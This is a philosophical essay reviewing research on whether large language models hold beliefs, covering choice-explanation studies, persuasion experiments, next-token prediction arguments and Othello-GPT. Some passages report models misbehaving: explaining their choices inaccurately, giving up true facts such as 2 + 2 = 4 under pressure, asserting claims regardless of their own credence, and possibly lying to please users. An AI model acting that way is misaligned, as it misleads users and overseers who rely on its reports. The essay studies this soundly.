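A model that can report how likely something is may be much worse at reporting why it made a choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had small and medium-sized models from four families choose between two options. In one task the options were drugs, which the prompts rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep to the treatment. Every pair involved a trade-off. They used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, then predicted its choices on 100 new ones.

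The predictions were right 80.4% of the time. But when the models named the attribute that had mattered most, their answers matched the estimated weights only 61.0% of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because two attributes mattered almost equally, and it fell to 11% when the leading attribute stood out most clearly. In 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the one with the greatest estimated weight, the researchers removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the attribute with the greatest estimated weight changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named attribute. The estimates were thus often a better guide to the models' choices than the models' own explanations.

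Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", a weak and local pattern that guides the model's choices but that the model can only partly describe. This pattern may not be belief. A model that favours effective drugs over safe ones might believe that efficacy does more for patients, or it might give efficacy more weight, which is closer to a preference. The model's poor explanations are only weak evidence against belief, because people are often wrong about their own reasons too.

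### Beliefs under pressure

Unlike these experiments, *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested models by arguing with them. The researchers tried to persuade eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5. Each conversation had 20 turns, and the researchers offered no evidence for the false claims. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model cannot really know anything because it only has its training data. They counted a model as giving way if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement.

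Every model eventually gave in, the older ones usually within three to eight turns. The newer ones were better at resisting appeals to friendship, but general arguments about knowledge still worked on them. They first conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, then applied this to ordinary facts, and eventually abandoned the fact in question. No model took the obvious option of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument but maintaining the claim anyway.

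The test was severe. The researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any of them. A model with a 10% chance of giving way at a certain turn would fail there 41% of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. The experiment had no human participants, and it did not check whether the models give up minor facts more easily than basic ones. Some models may also have been playing along, despite instructions not to. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described the sun circling above like a lamp across a ceiling, which reads more like storytelling than a change of mind.

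Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these commitments did not function as core beliefs, the kind that people protect even when they lose an argument. They could still have been ordinary beliefs. Someone who believes that a friend lives in Germany will drop the belief on hearing that the friend has moved, but they did believe it before. Oddly, though, the models gave up 2 + 2 = 4 without being told anything against it.

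### Paris and the periodic table

Schwitzgebel thinks an LLM can come closer to believing some things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, than others, such as that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese. It answered iron, which it said was element 27. It then listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it gave a right or wrong answer without contradicting itself.

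The model had some of the dispositions of a person who believes the fact about cobalt: it could put the elements in order and sometimes gave the correct answer. It lacked others, since it answered inconsistently and contradicted itself within a few lines. Even older models had far more of the dispositions of a person who believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a 2023 post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes suggesting to GPT-4 that the capital was Nice. The model corrected him, and it used the fact about Paris to recommend places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. Newer models would probably get cobalt right too, but they will waver in the same way on other, more obscure facts.

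Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated both answers flatly rather than expressing moderate confidence in cobalt, so the difference isn't one of credence. Paris isn't a perfect case either, since some of the models in the experiment by Sokol and colleagues came to accept Barcelona as the capital of Spain. On Schwitzgebel's view, a belief is like a personality trait. A person can be extraverted at work and shy at parties, and there may be no exact point at which they become an extravert. He likewise expects no sharp line between what a model believes\* and what it merely wavers about, and he would attribute a belief\* when doing so is accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

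### The case for all or nothing

A representationalist can reply that Schwitzgebel has mistaken unreliable access to a belief for partial possession of it. A man who knows his sister's telephone number may misdial it when tired, but we don't conclude that he only partly believes it is her number. He has the information stored, and something went wrong when he used it. Perhaps Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise had a stored representation of cobalt's position and sometimes failed to retrieve it, or perhaps it had none and worked out the answer afresh each time, with mixed success. Either way, there would be a definite answer to whether it had the belief, however erratic its behaviour.

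Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions do not refute this. They say that the better a state meets the conditions, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like, but a description can be more or less helpful without being more or less true. Pregnancy, for example, does not come in degrees, even though a doctor's evidence for it can be stronger or weaker.

Another argument comes from Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis, who, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, made coherence a precondition for having any beliefs. For Davidson, an isolated "belief" that did not fit with others would not be a belief. A system whose answers were too disorderly would then have no beliefs, rather than a few partial ones. A yes-or-no answer would also be useful in practice, since anyone who accuses a model of deception has to say whether it believed the opposite of what it told people.

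The argument from coherence is the weakest of these, because coherence comes in degrees and any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. The practical argument shows only that we sometimes have to draw a line, as we do when we set a voting age, not that a natural line exists. The argument about access is much stronger, but it depends on a fact about the network that questioning the model probably can't settle. Researchers would have to find out whether a stable state representing cobalt's position remains in place while the model gives the wrong answer. If it does, and the model uses that state when it answers correctly, the comparison with the misdialled number is apt. If the state changes with the wording of the question, the model may have had nothing definite to retrieve, and "partly believes" would be the more accurate description.

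## Does next-token prediction rule out belief?

Some people see no point in searching a network for a stable state about cobalt, because they think the way developers build LLMs already shows that the models believe nothing. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers train an LLM only to predict text.
2. A system that only predicts text has no stake in whether the text is true.
3. A system with no stake in truth believes nothing.

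The conclusion of this argument is that LLMs believe nothing. People who make the argument rarely state the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The argument also depends heavily on what "a stake in truth" means. It might mean that training rewarded the system for being right, that the system can check what it says, or that it has goals it will fail to reach if it is wrong.

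### Shanahan's version

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the most careful version of the argument, which is about checking. A network will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first answer is a fact and the second comes from a novel, but in both cases the network only estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though the resulting phrase doesn't state a fact.

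These are different things to know, but a system could know both. A quiz writer, for example, may know which answer most people will give and which is right.

Shanahan sees no category mistake in asking whether a whole chat assistant has beliefs, but he thinks a simple one has none because it cannot find out whether what it says is true. On his view, something counts as a belief about the world only if its owner can revise it in light of evidence from the world. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he points out that a person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, which a text-only assistant can't do.

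He allows that the word "belief" fits better as developers add images, then tools such as web search, then a body in the real world or in a 3D game. In 2022 he was still wary of applying the word to robots. In a robot system called SayCan, an LLM proposed steps such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to check whether each step was possible, but the LLM had learned language from text alone. In the later note he also rejects a conclusion some readers drew from his first paper, that LLMs are "just" next-token predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. He is concerned with when the word is appropriate. By his own scale it has become more appropriate since 2022, because ordinary chat assistants can now search the web, run code and interpret images.

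### More than prediction

It is roughly true that developers train base models only to predict text, but they train chat assistants further on good answers and human ratings. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that this further training can give a model a new function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. People also use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company designed it to displace water and seems never to have changed the formula for that use, so the three philosophers say it is not really a lubricant. They think an LLM is more like Play-Doh, because developers have adjusted it to answer questions and give advice.

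Shanahan anticipated this objection. He thinks further training only skews the model's probabilities towards words that human raters would approve of. He also imagines developers who skip pretraining and instead reward random strings of tokens whenever they happen to make sense. With vast amounts of time and human feedback, they would get a model with much the same abilities. He concludes that the finished model matters more than how it was trained.

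That seems right, but it undermines the deflationists' argument, because they try to infer what a model lacks from how developers trained it. They are left with the more modest claim that every LLM still works by assigning probabilities to the next token.

### Does training reward truth?

A deflationist can accept that there is further training but deny that it rewards truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human ratings reward answers for being fluent, helpful and pleasant, which leaves models indifferent to whether their answers are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports supporting evidence. After training on human ratings, the model Llama-3-8b asserted claims more often, especially claims in which its measured degree of belief was low.

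However, a speaker who is indifferent to truth may still have beliefs. A car salesman may say whatever closes the deal and still believe that the brakes are worn. *Machine Bullshit* relies on a measure of the model's beliefs to show how little its claims depend on them, though a deflationist could say that this measure is only a probability. As well as using ratings, developers train models on mathematics and programming problems for which software can check the answers, and they reward the model for correct ones.

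Training on prediction alone can favour a model that keeps track of facts. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model will predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represents some physics. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a change to a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The researchers also excluded a quarter of the possible games from training, and the model did equally well on those, so it had not simply memorised games.

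A deflationist can reply that Othello is an easy case, because it is hard to predict legal moves without keeping track of the pieces. Ordinary text contains myths, lies and novels, and the network has to predict those too. Prediction therefore rewards a model for tracking the truth only to the extent that writers do. This is a good point, but much of what people write is true, so prediction still rewards tracking the truth to some extent. Shanahan goes too far when he says that the network's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

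### Explaining belief away

Even if training rewards truth only indirectly, ruling out belief requires a further argument. *Deflating Deflationism* examines two general strategies for debunking claims about the minds of LLMs, one based on the models' failures and the other on their causal history.

Critics who appeal to failures infer that a model never had an ability if it solves a problem but fails when someone rewords it slightly. Similarly, a tutor will suspect that a student has memorised the answers if the student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. According to the paper, such failures are evidence, but they can have other causes. For example, models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as letters.

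The paper draws here on a 2024 work by Raphaël Millière and Rathkopf, who apply to LLMs the distinction between competence (an underlying ability) and performance (which may fall short of it). They also warn against assuming that a model's solution is not general merely because it differs from a human one. Their points are about cognitive abilities, not specifically belief. Deflationists can reply that attributing failures to performance becomes less convincing when failures are common, and *Deflating Deflationism* agrees that a sufficiently bad pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability.

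The appeal to causal history is closer to the argument from prediction. In one version, if next-token prediction already explains why a model answers "Paris", there is no need to add that it believes Paris is the capital. This works only if the two explanations compete and the one based on prediction is better. Often they don't compete. If a neuroscientist explained a man's walk to the fridge, few people would conclude that the man had no beliefs about beer. Similarly, a model that has to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" faces a logic task as well as a prediction task.

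The explanation in terms of next-token prediction is also not clearly better. It is simpler, but it would fit any answer, including "Nice", so it doesn't help us predict what the model will say next. Attributing beliefs to the model does help, and Smolin and Wilder found that it works well for the most capable models.

In another version of the argument, LLMs lack certain mental states because they have the wrong history. Emily Bender and colleagues, for example, argue that a model's text expresses no intention to communicate, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Anyone who extends this argument to belief has to show that belief requires a particular history, which is a controversial claim.

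A deflationist would do better to say that the model only matches superficial patterns, because that claim predicts that the model will fail on reworded questions. But the claim does not follow from how the model was trained, since a network could learn to predict tokens either by superficial matching or by something more like reasoning. Only tests of the model can show which it does.

### Levels of description

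Henry Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), explains why a complete account of an LLM's computations would not make talk of belief redundant. He uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system is for, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The human sense of temperature, for example, serves to detect when it is too hot or too cold. It compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive receptors, and nerve cells carry those signals. These descriptions complement each other, and a psychological description can be true alongside them. Likewise, describing a model as predicting tokens or multiplying matrices leaves open whether it has beliefs.

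Shevlin adds that some mental concepts depend on the mechanism more than others. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they do well when asked to imagine rotating an object. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have a different kind, because imagery has to work in a certain way. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and doubts that machines could have deep states such as nausea. He considers belief comparatively "shallow", because we attribute it from stable patterns of behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong, without asking how her brain works.

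The obvious reply is that belief requires more than this. Fodor required inner representations with a particular structure, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that evidence against a belief makes the believer uncomfortable. Shevlin accepts that LLMs probably don't meet the second standard. He suggests looking for a broader category that covers both humans and LLMs, just as biologists' category of vision includes insects, whose light-sensitive cells work differently from ours. He admits that the search may find nothing useful. A deflationist who relies on a demanding theory of belief therefore has a respectable position, but its support comes from that theory, and the fact that LLMs predict tokens adds little.

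### A name for something new

Other sceptics compare an LLM to a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. It implies that an LLM's words have only derivative meaning, just as "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because the person who wrote the original was referring to him.

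They first defend the view against the objection that LLMs write entirely new sentences. A simple program that swaps names at random could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is meaningful, though false, and both its name and its structure come from human text.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", an 18th-century pamphleteer who attacked the French monarchy, was a major figure in the Revolution, grew paranoid and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model could not have copied the reference. The case would be clearer still if a model drew a new picture out of typed characters and named its parts, because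 those parts would not have existed before. The simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to something, and a system with intentions would have beliefs too.

Bibliotechnists could trace the reference back to the people who rated the model's answers, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the output. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a model that wasn't trained on ratings could probably do the task too. They also think the name would still refer if the model's creators had built it for another purpose, or if a random process had generated the prompt. They find the appeal to readers the most promising, but object that readers would understand the same words equally well if wind had formed them in sand, even though the words would then mean nothing.

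The appeal to readers may be stronger than Lederman and Mahowald allow. The wind has no connection with human usage, whereas the model describes Starlight in words it learned from human writing, and a reader can use them to work out who is meant. But each such addition complicates bibliotechnism, and Lederman and Mahowald count that against it. They claim to have found only some evidence of belief, and that evidence depends on giving interpretationism some credence.

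### Action and stable attitudes

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the objection that a text-only model has no contact with the things its words are about. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the network, so cats are causally connected to the network. A thing need not even cause its representation. Falling air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, so the barometer can represent a storm that has not yet happened.

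Another objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that believers must be able to change their beliefs in response to evidence. A language model's weights are fixed after training, so it appears unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the model still responds to new information within a conversation. The change is lost when the conversation ends, so this is a better reason to attribute beliefs to a single chat than to the network.

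They are much less sure about action. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. His view suggests the most plausible reading of the premise that a believer needs a stake in truth, which is that a system that wants nothing, and so loses nothing by being wrong, has no beliefs. Read that way, the premise is defensible, and the argument has some force against base models. It has less force against a coding agent, which breaks a task into steps, runs tests and tries again when its plan fails. If the agent is wrong about what a file contains, it may not finish the job.

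Deflationists can reply that the goal belongs to the user who typed it in. Goldstein and Levinstein take this objection seriously, and add that current agents start each session with a blank slate and that slight changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's behaviour. They think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it sometimes lies. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also suggests that the network might have no mind but produce a character that does, or that the character might be only a simulation in the user's mind.

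Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They expect representationalists to settle it more easily than interpretationists will, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network. But even a representationalist would have to show that the same internal states keep guiding the model's behavior when the prompt changes.
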